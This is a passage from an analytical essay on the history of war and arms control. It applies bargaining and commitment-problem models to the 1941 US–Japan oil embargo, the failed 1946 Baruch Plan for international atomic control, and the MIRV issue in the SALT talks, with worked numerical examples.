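If B waits, A will later leave it only as much as B could then get by fighting, which works out at 0.2 per period. The most A can do to make up for this is to give B the whole prize in the first period. The best peace that A can credibly promise is therefore worth

1 + (0.9 × 0.2)/0.1 = 2.8

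to B, so B attacks. More generally, the declining state attacks if

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)².

In the example the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01.

If war also reduces A's payoff by 1, A can expect only 2 from fighting now. A deal that gave B 70% of the prize in every period would be worth 7 to B and 3 to A, so both would prefer it to war. But once A is stronger, it can demand 80%, and B will do no better by fighting than by agreeing. A may intend to keep its promise when it makes it, but B knows that A will be able to demand more later.

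Fearon stresses that in a preventive war like this one, B fears the peace it will have to accept when A is stronger, and need not expect A ever to attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows more generally that bargaining breaks down if power shifts in a single period by more than the total to be shared minus what each side could secure by fighting. When war destroys a fraction d of the prize and both sides are very patient, the declining state attacks if its rival's chance of winning will rise by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the prize, and about 43 points if it destroys three-tenths. The 40-point shift in the example would therefore lead to war in the first case but not in the second.

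So the result depends a good deal on how destructive the war would be. Fearon's formula makes war look easier to start, because B accepts a fixed loss to win a prize that lasts for ever. With the numbers above, B would attack even if A's chance of winning were going to rise only from 30% to 35%.

### Did the embargo create the shift in power?

In the short run, Japan resembles state B. Morton writes that by 1940 its navy was more powerful than the American and British fleets in the Pacific combined. But the US Congress had voted that year to enlarge the American navy by about 70%, and after July 1941 Japan was also running out of fuel. Suzuki was warning about the kind of peace Fearon describes when he said that an exhausted Japan would be "unable to rise in the future".

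Fearon's model fits less well in one respect, because it takes the shift in power as given, while the embargo was a policy Roosevelt could have reversed. The American naval programme would have weakened Japan's position anyway, but more slowly. Without the embargo, Japan might have kept its military advantage into 1942 or 1943.

Fearon points out that a rising state can have good reason to limit its new strength if doing so prevents an attack. For the United States, that would have meant selling oil again. But if Japan had given up its bases in return, the United States could have cut off the oil later, when Japan was less able to respond. If the United States had supplied the oil first, Japan could have stored it and fought later. Each side would have had to rely on the other's goodwill after giving up its best means of pressure.

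Small monthly shipments would have reduced this problem, since either side could have stopped without losing much. Powell's analysis supports this approach, because it finds that concessions that change military strength need not lead to war if each one changes it only slightly. The American interim draft was therefore better designed than either a full restoration of trade or the Hull note. But Gerow liked it partly because American defences would be stronger when it expired. By then Japan would also have lost the best season for attacking, so three months of civilian oil might not have been enough to persuade it to wait.

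Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, doubt that Japan was a declining power. Its economy grew from 15% of the size of the American economy in 1929 to 23% in 1940, and in the standard models a rising state should wait rather than start a war. They argue that American control over resources caused the war, rather than a shift in power.

In their model, a weak state hesitates to invest because a stronger one can take much of the return. Suppose, as an invented example, that an investment of I produces 20√I. A country that kept everything would invest 100 and produce 200, for a net gain of 100. If it could keep only 30% of what it produced, it would do best to invest 9 and produce 60, leaving a net gain of only 51 for the two countries to share. Together they therefore lose 49 by staying at peace. If war would cost them less than that in total, no bargain can satisfy both,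 and the weak country may fight even with poor odds.

This explains why Japan might gamble on a war it would probably lose. It explains the choice of December 1941 less well, and Monteiro and Debs treat the timing of a war as a separate question from its cause. Their growth figures also stop before the embargo. Japan could easily have been rising over a decade and declining over the next eighteen months, and in the autumn of 1941 its leaders were mostly concerned with the coming months.

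### Pressure that shortens the time for talks

McCormack and Pascoe argue in *Sanctions and Preventive War* (2017) that sanctions can prevent wars by slowing the growth of a rival that is gaining power dangerously fast, so that nobody needs to attack it first. American leaders in 1941 had some reason to think this way about Japan. But an oil embargo weakens a country with large stocks only gradually. Japan was as strong on 27 July as it had been on the 25th, and its leaders now knew that it would be much weaker in 1943.

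In *Pearl Harbor*, Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) conclude that coercion can lead to war when it "works too well". In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, Record (2009) attributes the war to mistakes by both sides. In Record's view, the Americans overestimated the deterrent effect of sanctions and underestimated the role of fear and honour in Japanese thinking, while the Japanese underestimated how united and determined an angry American public would be.

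The pressure did produce some concessions, including an offer to leave southern Indochina that Japan would probably not have made in July. But a government that expects to grow weaker has little time to improve its offer, and every week the other side spends studying a draft looks to it like deliberate delay. If the United States had threatened to stop the oil before Japan moved into southern Indochina, Japan could have avoided the loss by staying out. Once the embargo had begun, Japan had to give something up to get its oil back, which its generals disliked far more.

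### Would either side have given way on China?

Japan's offers on China changed little. In September Japan demanded that Britain and the United States stop helping Chiang and stay out of any settlement. In Proposal A it offered to withdraw its soldiers, but with exceptions that would have kept some in parts of China until about 1966. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, told Nomura that he could compromise on other matters but not on this one.

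The Americans were equally firm that a final settlement must include a complete withdrawal from China. They considered postponing the question in the interim draft, and Proposal B also left the troops in China where they were. However, Proposal B would have required the United States not to interfere in Japan's negotiations with China, which in practice meant cutting off aid to Chiang. The two governments came closest to agreement when they left China out of the deal, which gave Chiang good reason to object.

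### The intercepted messages

The United States was reading Japan's diplomatic messages through a codebreaking programme called MAGIC. Roosevelt followed the Japanese argument over the 2 July decision through these messages and called it "a real drag-down and knock-out fight". Export Law Blog's *Economic Sanctions and War* quotes an intercepted cable of 31 July in which the foreign minister told Nomura that Japan had to secure the raw materials of the South Seas "to save its very life". American leaders therefore had early evidence that the embargo was pushing Japan toward the Dutch oilfields.

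The intercepts also made Japan's offers look worse. Hull knew that Proposal B was Japan's last and that Tokyo had set a deadline, so he saw it as an ultimatum before Nomura presented it. Translation errors made this worse. Lawyers at the Tokyo war crimes trial later compared some intercepts with the Japanese originals. In one, Togo had described an offer as containing virtually Japan's final concessions, but the American translators had rendered this as "our revised ultimatum".

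Such translation errors probably harmed Hull's trust in the Japanese somewhat, but they are unlikely to have decided the outcome. Even in a perfect translation, Proposal A would have kept Japanese troops in China for 25 years. Hull was also right that Japan was preparing to attack while it negotiated.

### Was a deal possible?

The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1958 that the United States had two limited aims in early 1941, to halt Japan's advance to the south and to weaken its tie to Germany. He thought the United States could have achieved both by the autumn, but it then insisted on freeing China as well. Japan's offers to leave southern Indochina and to decide for itself what the Tripartite Pact required give this argument some support.

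Vasquez and Owsiak go further and conclude that Roosevelt wanted war. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, had turned the freeze into a total oil embargo. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt knew, but Vasquez and Owsiak think he did. Their conclusion that he wanted war is hard to reconcile with his government's work on an interim agreement in late November, when his military advisers were asking for more time. Monteiro and Debs mention another possible motive for the embargo, to deter Japan from attacking the Soviet Union.

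Morton finds that there was apparently no way to reconcile the two governments over China. Monteiro and Debs report that Japanese leaders reached a similar conclusion at the time. They came to regard their policies and those of the United States as "mutually incompatible" and expected the conflict to end in war.

Distinguishing a settlement from a truce makes these positions easier to reconcile. A settlement would have required Tojo's army to leave China or the United States to abandon Chiang, and neither was likely. A three-month truce would have required much less. It might also have lasted longer than planned, because the Red Army began driving the Germans back from Moscow on 5 December, and Japan's leaders had already hesitated when the German advance slowed. If they had doubted a German victory, they would have had less reason to join the war.

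A truce would have harmed the Chinese most. Roblin accepts in *How Imperial Japan's War on China Led to War with America* that compromise could have averted the Pacific war, but only by enabling an occupation that killed an estimated three to five million Chinese citizens.

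## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1946–1949

The diplomats of 1941 had to reach an agreement before Japan's oil ran out. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, those who tried to prevent a nuclear arms race had more time. No other country tested an atomic bomb for four years, and some people had begun thinking about the problem before the first bomb existed.

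Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea of international control to 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Two American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and in June 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each presented a plan to it.

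### A monopoly for the United Nations

The American plan began as a report by a committee headed by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government development agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the bomb project's leading physicist, guided the consultants who drafted it.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that inspectors could not police a ban by visiting plants that governments owned. It proposed instead that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could do harmless work under licence. Inspectors would not have to judge what a dangerous plant was for, because only the Authority could lawfully run one.

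The consultants also planned for the system's possible collapse. The Authority would spread its plants over several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them. As another safeguard, the consultants wanted to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but making such fuel is not technically possible.

Under the plan in the committee's March 1946 report, the United States would hand over its knowledge, its plants and finally its bombs in stages. The report set no date for the United States to stop making new bombs.

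### Baruch, Gromyko and the order of steps

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed important parts of it. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) contains the text of his 14 June speech to the commission. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a different plan.

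| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A UN authority manages all dangerous plants and licenses and inspects the rest | Two UN committees exchange information and watch over a ban |
| First steps | The authority starts work, with an early survey of uranium and thorium | A treaty bans making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | They go once control and punishments are working | They go within three months of the treaty taking effect |
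| Violations | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes violations under its own laws; the veto stays |

The two governments disagreed most about who should act first. The United States was rapidly shrinking its army, and its officials thought they needed the bomb to protect Europe until international control was working. If they destroyed their bombs first, the Soviet Union could delay the inspectors indefinitely.

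The Soviet Union had the opposite worry, that it would have to reveal its secrets before the United States had committed itself. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, told the president that the Russians held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. The Baruch Plan asked them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs while most of the plan was being carried out.

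Both objections were sound, but the risks differed somewhat. If the deal had collapsed, the United States could have rebuilt its bombs, but American bomber crews would still have known where the Soviet mines and laboratories were. Rebuilding would have taken time, however, and the Soviet army would have had little to fear in the meantime.

Breaking the exchange into small steps might have helped with Japan's oil, but it was harder with atomic energy. Even the first Soviet disclosures might have served as a target list. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and was hiding how few it had, so it could not easily have given them up one at a time. In December 1945 the State Department drafted a looser plan in which a later stage could begin before an earlier one was complete, but the UN resolution that set up the commission called for each stage to succeed before the next began.

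### The veto

Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto punishment, and Baruch wanted to remove this right in atomic matters. He said that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left no time for long debate. The delegates received his speech warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some privately called his veto clause "unrealistic".

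Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause was pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by going to war, whatever the Charter said. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he could no longer compromise on it.

The veto probably mattered more to the Soviet Union than these critics acknowledged. Most UN members sided with the United States, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American". Without a veto, a hostile majority could have declared the Soviet Union guilty and authorised punishment even if the Soviets had kept the treaty.

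Soviet leaders moved a little on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's files. In October 1946, Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification. In November, Stalin let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The timing suggests that Stalin cared more about strengthening the Soviet argument than about establishing inspections.

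On 31 December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but everyone knew the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. A US Department of Energy history on OSTI calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although a token debate continued into 1948. In November 1948 Soviet diplomats still had instructions to treat quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons, according to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

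### Two programmes that never paused

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. In 1946 his scientists were struggling to build an experimental reactor. They got some help from an official American account of the bomb project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Meanwhile, the United States kept making bombs and secretly tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium.

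American leaders felt little urgency because they expected to stay ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to use it. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners. The United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the world's stock of nuclear weapons passed 100 in 1949 and 10,000 by 1959.

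A country about to lose its monopoly on atomic weapons has a motive for preventive war, and several American generals and columnists wanted one, but Truman did not attack. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that voters were tired of war, that the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe in response, and that the government was too confident of its lead to feel rushed. The overconfidence that made American negotiators inflexible may also have helped prevent a war.

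### When a deal needs no inspectors

The talks ended before anyone could try out an inspection system, so they do not show whether any system could have satisfied both sides. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so rarely let inspectors look wherever they like, when a state that means to keep a deal could remove the fear of cheating this way. That fear is the usual explanation for the lack of arms control.

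In their model, state B may arm and state A worries that it will. A offers B better terms in their other disputes, and B in return does not arm. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. Suppose first that A relies only on its own spies and sensors. A deal is then possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat for one period:

- k is the cost of trying to arm.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that the attempt succeeds within the period.
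- G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it.
- δ discounts later payoffs, as in Fearon's model.

The left side is what B risks. S is the surplus, everything the two sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict, and it is the most A can offer B for good behaviour. B loses S if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons. B also loses S if the attempt fails and A detects it, which happens with probability τ (tau).

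For example, let δ be 0.9, λ 0.1, k 1 and G 30. One period of cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 1.7 to B. If A has a 10% chance of detecting the cheating, the left side is 0.171S, so the surplus S must be at least about 10. If the chance is 80%, the left side is 0.738S, and a surplus of about 2.3 is enough.

| Chance of detection, τ | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
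| Surplus needed, S | 18.9 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Improving monitoring from poor to fair helps far more than improving it from good to perfect. If the surplus is 5, A needs only a 31% chance of detecting an attempt in each period.

The formula also implies that a weapon is harder to limit when a state can build it quickly (high λ), hide it easily (low τ) or gain a great deal by having it (high G). Both plans of 1946 aimed at zero nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of zero needs more monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few hidden bombs matter less to a rival that has 100 of its own.

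### When inspectors are dangerous

If A's own means are too weak, B can let inspectors in, which raises τ. But inspectors may learn other things, such as where B's air defences are, and A could use that knowledge in an attack. The first condition still applies, with S and G adjusted because A can now punish B by attacking with what it has learned. There is also a second condition:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

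W is what A can expect from using the inspectors' information to attack or out-arm B. N is what B can expect once it has the new weapons, and V is what B can expect without a deal. The 1 is the value of everything in dispute for one period, and the right side is its value forever.

The condition compares the deal with what each side could get by breaking it openly. A could exploit what it has learned, and B could expel the inspectors and start to arm. If those two options together are worth more than the total the two sides can divide between them, no division can make both keep the deal.

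Continuing the example, suppose everything in dispute is worth 10 per period instead of 1, so holding it forever is worth 100. Without a deal, A expects 55 and B expects 40, which leaves the surplus of 5. Since G was 30, N is 70. The second condition then limits W to about 58.1. If inspections improve A's prospects in a conflict by 2, at B's expense, a deal is possible as long as inspectors have at least a 35% chance of catching an attempt. If inspections improve A's prospects by 4, no deal is possible, even if inspectors would catch every violation.

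The transparency–security trade-off is that inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal how to defeat the inspected state. In their model, Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal always exists without this trade-off, however quickly the inspected state could arm. In an online appendix, they find much the same when both sides can arm.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors must see and what else is at the sites they visit. Plants that make bomb material are large and few, but turning that material into weapons takes little space. A state could do it at any of its military bases, so inspectors would have to visit many secret places. The trade-off is milder in a country with a free press and privately owned plants, because much of what inspectors might notice is already public.

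### Iraq after 1991

After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and admit UN inspectors. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it hoped to revive them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to end programmes that no longer existed. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off prevented a deal that would have left both governments better off.

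The United States could not rely on its own intelligence. Before the war, Iraq hid how advanced its nuclear work was. For years afterwards it hid most of its biological programme, which came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Iraq's scientists also knew how to start again.

The inspectors therefore needed to see almost everything, including the presidential palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassins. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. Most of the inspections Iraq obstructed were at such sites. On captured tapes, Saddam's officials discuss the danger. American leaders mostly took the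 obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide.

Other researchers doubt that any inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that an American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, proved it after the invasion at modest cost. That shows it was technically possible, but because the team worked in an occupied country, its success is little evidence of what an independent government would accept.

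They go further and say that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, but this is less certain. The United States was already trying to remove Saddam during the inspections, and if it also had other reasons for wanting him gone, clean inspections might not have saved him.

### Battleships and aircraft between the wars

The Washington and London naval treaties limited the great powers' largest warships and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. The treaties did not provide for inspectors, but battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so ordinary spies and newspaper reports were enough to reveal a new one. The British Admiralty admitted that it might miss small excesses in tonnage, but these mattered little. In the model's terms, τ was high while λ and G were low.

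Armies and air forces were different because a country with conscription could call up trained men within weeks, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Spies could not tell a government how its rival might use its reservists or factories. Inspectors could have helped, since both Britain and France thought Allied supervision of Germany in the early 1920s had worked.

The British refused to accept such inspectors themselves because their stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The minister for the navy spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and an inspection would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. The Americans feared that the Japanese would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. The powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces.

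In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman find little sign in the records they examined that governments limited battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons, the kind Jervis expects peaceful states to ban. Each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

### The Cold War and the figure of 40%

Cold War officials knew from the start that inspection involved a trade-off. In 1951 the CIA advised that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets, so it recommended limiting them. A Soviet disarmament proposal of 1959 raised the same difficulty from the Soviet side.

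American negotiators sometimes proposed giving inspectors access that their own government would have found unsafe, because they were confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad for doing so. Later agreements mostly avoided the need for on-site inspection by limiting weapons that satellites could count, until the two sides accepted inspectors on their own soil in 1987.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure is the total cost of races in which the trade-off blocked at least one deal, and governments might have spent most of that money on arms anyway. Governments could also have had several reasons for refusing a given inspection, and a mention of the risk of spying in the archives does not show how much it influenced the decision.

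### Why did the plan of 1946 fail?

The trade-off between inspection and security fits 1946 well in one respect. The Americans knew almost nothing about the Soviet programme, so they needed wide access, but Soviet leaders feared it would expose their mines and plants to a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

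Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party can ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. The Atomic Development Authority could in principle have done this, but Skobeltsyn's remark shows why it would not have reassured Moscow. A third party helps only if both sides believe that it is neutral and that their rival's spies cannot infiltrate it.

Many historians put more weight on mistrust and ideology. The American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet atomic spying deepened the mistrust. But mistrust alone does not explain the failure, since inspection is meant to let states that distrust each other make a deal. Mistrust mattered largely because it made inspection look dangerous. The Soviet government would have lost less by revealing its uranium mines if it had expected no American attack.

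Stalin's determination to have the bomb is a more serious rival explanation. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building it, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The Wilson Center account describes a Soviet government that wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly while the Soviets caught up. If Stalin would have built a bomb even after the United States had given up all of its own, he was not negotiating in good faith and better inspections would not have helped. Gromyko's second remark leaves some doubt, because a leader who is sure that his rival will stay armed has reason to arm even if he would have accepted a world without the bomb, and nobody made Stalin an offer that would have tested whether he would.

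Some historians think the Americans never meant to make such an offer, and one calls the Baruch Plan an obvious propaganda ploy. The demand for an early survey of Soviet uranium and the fight over the veto give this view some support. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, but think the people who drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal report sincerely believed it could work. But that report also had the United States give up its bombs last, so a more generous negotiator than Baruch would still have faced the Soviet objection to the order of steps.

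Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. This seems right, and it limits what the case can prove about any one of them. They doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have saved the plan, and suggest that success would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of roughly equal strength. Equality would at least have made the order of steps easier to settle, since each side could have given up the same thing at the same time.

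## Multiple warheads and the SALT talks, 1968–1979

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal, as they had not been in 1946. Each could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other, and in November 1969 they opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The talks led to a treaty that kept missile defences very small, but they did not stop a new kind of missile that carried multiple warheads and made striking first more attractive. The United States was already testing this missile when the talks began.

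### What multiple warheads change

Early long-range missiles carried one warhead each. A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) carries several and can send each to a different target. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles at 1,054, and MIRVs were a cheap way to double or triple the number of warheads on them, as Kieninger explains in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). MIRVs could also overwhelm the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that the Soviet Union began building around Moscow in 1966.

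If a warhead aimed at a silo destroys the missile inside with probability k, and each attacking missile carries m warheads aimed at different silos, then each missile fired destroys an average of mk enemy missiles. With one warhead per missile, mk cannot exceed 1, so the attacker uses at least as many missiles as it destroys. With three, the attacker destroys more missiles than it uses if k is above one-third.

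In the next table, each side starts with 100 missiles in silos, and k is 80%.

| | Attacker fires | Attacker has left | Victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead per missile, one aimed at each silo | 100 missiles | Nothing | 20 missiles with 20 warheads |
| Three warheads per missile, two aimed at each silo | 67 missiles | 33 missiles with 99 warheads | 4 missiles with 12 warheads |

The two sides start out equal in both rows. An attacker without MIRVs disarms itself, while one with MIRVs ends up with about eight times as many warheads as its victim. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, also wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* in 1983 that multiple warheads would restore the attacker's advantage even if both sides had equal numbers of missiles and warheads.

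The example covers only missiles in silos, but both countries also had bombers and missile submarines. The Defense Department's official history says that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Even then, the United States could have retaliated. The danger was that leaders in a crisis might feel they had to launch their silo-based missiles before they lost them.

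### Building the weapon and negotiating about it

The table shows the development of MIRVs alongside the diplomacy. Most of the dates come from Kieninger, but the deployment dates come from a case study, *The Origin of MIRV*. It puts the first Soviet deployment in 1975, while Kieninger puts it in 1974.

| | Weapons | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | President Johnson authorises the MIRV programme | |
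| 1967 | | Johnson presses for talks at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey; the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, avoids the subject |
| 1968 | First American test, 16 August | The Soviet Union agrees to talks, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia prevents them |
| 1969 | American tests continue | Talks open in Helsinki in November |
| 1970 | The United States finishes testing in the summer and deploys MIRVs on land | Each side offers a MIRV ban in April that the other will not accept |
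| 1971 | American MIRVs on submarines | The two governments agree in May to limit defences and offensive missiles together |
| 1972 | About 5,900 American and 3,700 Soviet warheads, by a White House count | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement, 26 May |
| 1973 | Soviet tests begin in the summer | The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, rejects an American plan for land-based MIRVs |
| 1974–75 | First Soviet deployment; the Soviet Union then adds about 500 warheads a year on land | Outline of a new treaty at Vladivostok, November 1974 |
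| 1978 | Soviet MIRVs on submarines | |
| 1979 | | SALT II signed in June |

The United States first tested MIRVs about three and a half years after Johnson's decision and finished testing less than two years later. Johnson first proposed talks in December 1966, almost five and a half years before the 1972 agreements, which did not cover MIRVs.

The best time for a ban on multiple warheads was between August 1968 and the summer of 1970, before the United States had finished testing them. The delegations first met fifteen months into that period, partly because of the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the change of president. After the 1968 election, Johnson's defence secretary, Clark Clifford, predicted that Nixon's team might need a year to catch up with Johnson's, and it did.

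A treaty takes years to negotiate, but the two sides could have agreed much sooner to stop testing multiple warheads. Senator Edward Brooke proposed this in April 1969, when the United States had tested them only a few times. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings that summer, and its report had a section on the "point of no return". Kissinger advised Nixon against a pause because it would limit his options.

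According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, in June 1969 Nixon asked General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Why not stop testing for a year?" Wheeler replied that the United States would be stuck with single warheads, while the Soviets might be satisfied with what they had. Soviet engineers were testing missiles with several warheads, and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, thought these tests might already have put the Soviet Union ahead.

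The meeting also illustrates Butterfield's problem. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, called the Soviet multiple warheads a first-strike weapon. Wheeler praised the accuracy of the new American missile, yet Laird then said the Soviets could not see the American programme as a threat to their silos. Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the delegation, asked whether both countries would be better off with MIRVs in ten years. He thought both would be worse off.

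### Counting warheads from outside

From above, a silo looks the same whether its missile carries one warhead or three. Satellites and radar can follow flight tests, however, so outsiders could check a ban on testing. Checking a ban on deployment would have required inspectors to examine the missiles themselves, which the Soviet Union refused as too intrusive, for much the same reasons as in 1946. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the chance of detecting a violation was fairly high while MIRVs still needed testing and very low once they worked.

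American officials disagreed about how well they could detect tests. Helms said that clouds always covered more than half of the areas his agency searched, but he expected to give timely warning of any cheating large enough to change the balance. Wheeler suggested that the Soviets might hide their work by testing on shorter-range missiles. But Kissinger's own scientific advisers, the State Department and an official advisory committee under John McCloy thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors.

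McCloy's side seems to have had the better case. By June 1969 the United States had tested MIRVs seven times on its Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more tests in the next year. A Soviet programme that needed a similar number would have been hard to hide. The Soviets might have hidden an occasional test, but that would not have given their commanders much confidence that they could destroy a thousand silos.

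Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, called it a myth that the time for a verifiable ban had passed. A ban verified by inspectors was still conceivable, and the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted inspectors on their own soil ten years later. But by 1977 both had MIRVs in service, so a ban would have required them to give up weapons they already relied on.

### The offers of April 1970

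Smith wanted to freeze missile launchers, MIRVs and ABMs all at once, a plan he called "Stop Where We Are". Without a MIRV ban, he warned, the two sides would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon dismissed the plan as a gimmick that might be useful for propaganda. He did not let Smith raise MIRVs at Helsinki, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either.

In March 1970 Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, argued in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a MIRV ban and very low ABM levels would serve American security best. The next month, both sides proposed a MIRV ban.

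| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on site | Required | None |

The United States had almost finished its tests, so a test ban would have stopped only the Soviet programme. American factories could have kept making and storing MIRVs. The Soviet offer would have let Soviet engineers catch up while stopping the United States from building what it had already developed.

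Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress but be unacceptable to Moscow. The records support him. In October 1969 Nixon had told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, writes in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that the offer also required inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of radars. According to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, Kissinger joked that the Soviets were very smart to want to ban something that only the Americans had.

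McCloy complained to Nixon that the offer would expose the United States to the charge of being unreasonable. He also doubted that anyone could negotiate a MIRV ban later if it were split from the rest of the deal. The United States never offered a test ban without inspectors, so nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted one. Kissinger wrote in 1983 that the Soviets had ignored American hints about MIRVs, while Smith thought they might have been waiting for Congress to force the issue. Krepon believes that hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs.

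Negotiators like Smith ran out of time largely because the president wanted them to. He preferred to keep the American lead, much as Tirpitz had preferred to keep building ships.

### Why the side that was behind refused to freeze

The Soviet Union had also refused limits. In 1964 it rejected an American proposal for a freeze on missile numbers, which would have made American superiority permanent. At Glassboro in 1967, Kosygin had no authority to bargain, and Soviet leaders wanted to reach equality before they negotiated.

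In 1973 the Soviet Union was behind again, this time in MIRVs. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger gave Nixon three options: a total freeze on MIRVs, a freeze only on land-based MIRVs, or a ban on MIRVs for the heaviest missiles with equal numbers on lighter ones. A total freeze would leave the United States with MIRVs on 350 land-based and 416 submarine missiles and the Soviets with none. Kissinger warned that it might lead the Soviets to demand that the Americans dismantle their MIRVs.

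Nixon chose the freeze on land-based MIRVs, which would have left the United States with 350 land-based missiles carrying them and the Soviet Union with none. The Soviets could have kept their lead in total missiles, but Brezhnev flatly refused the proposal. In August Kissinger told the new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

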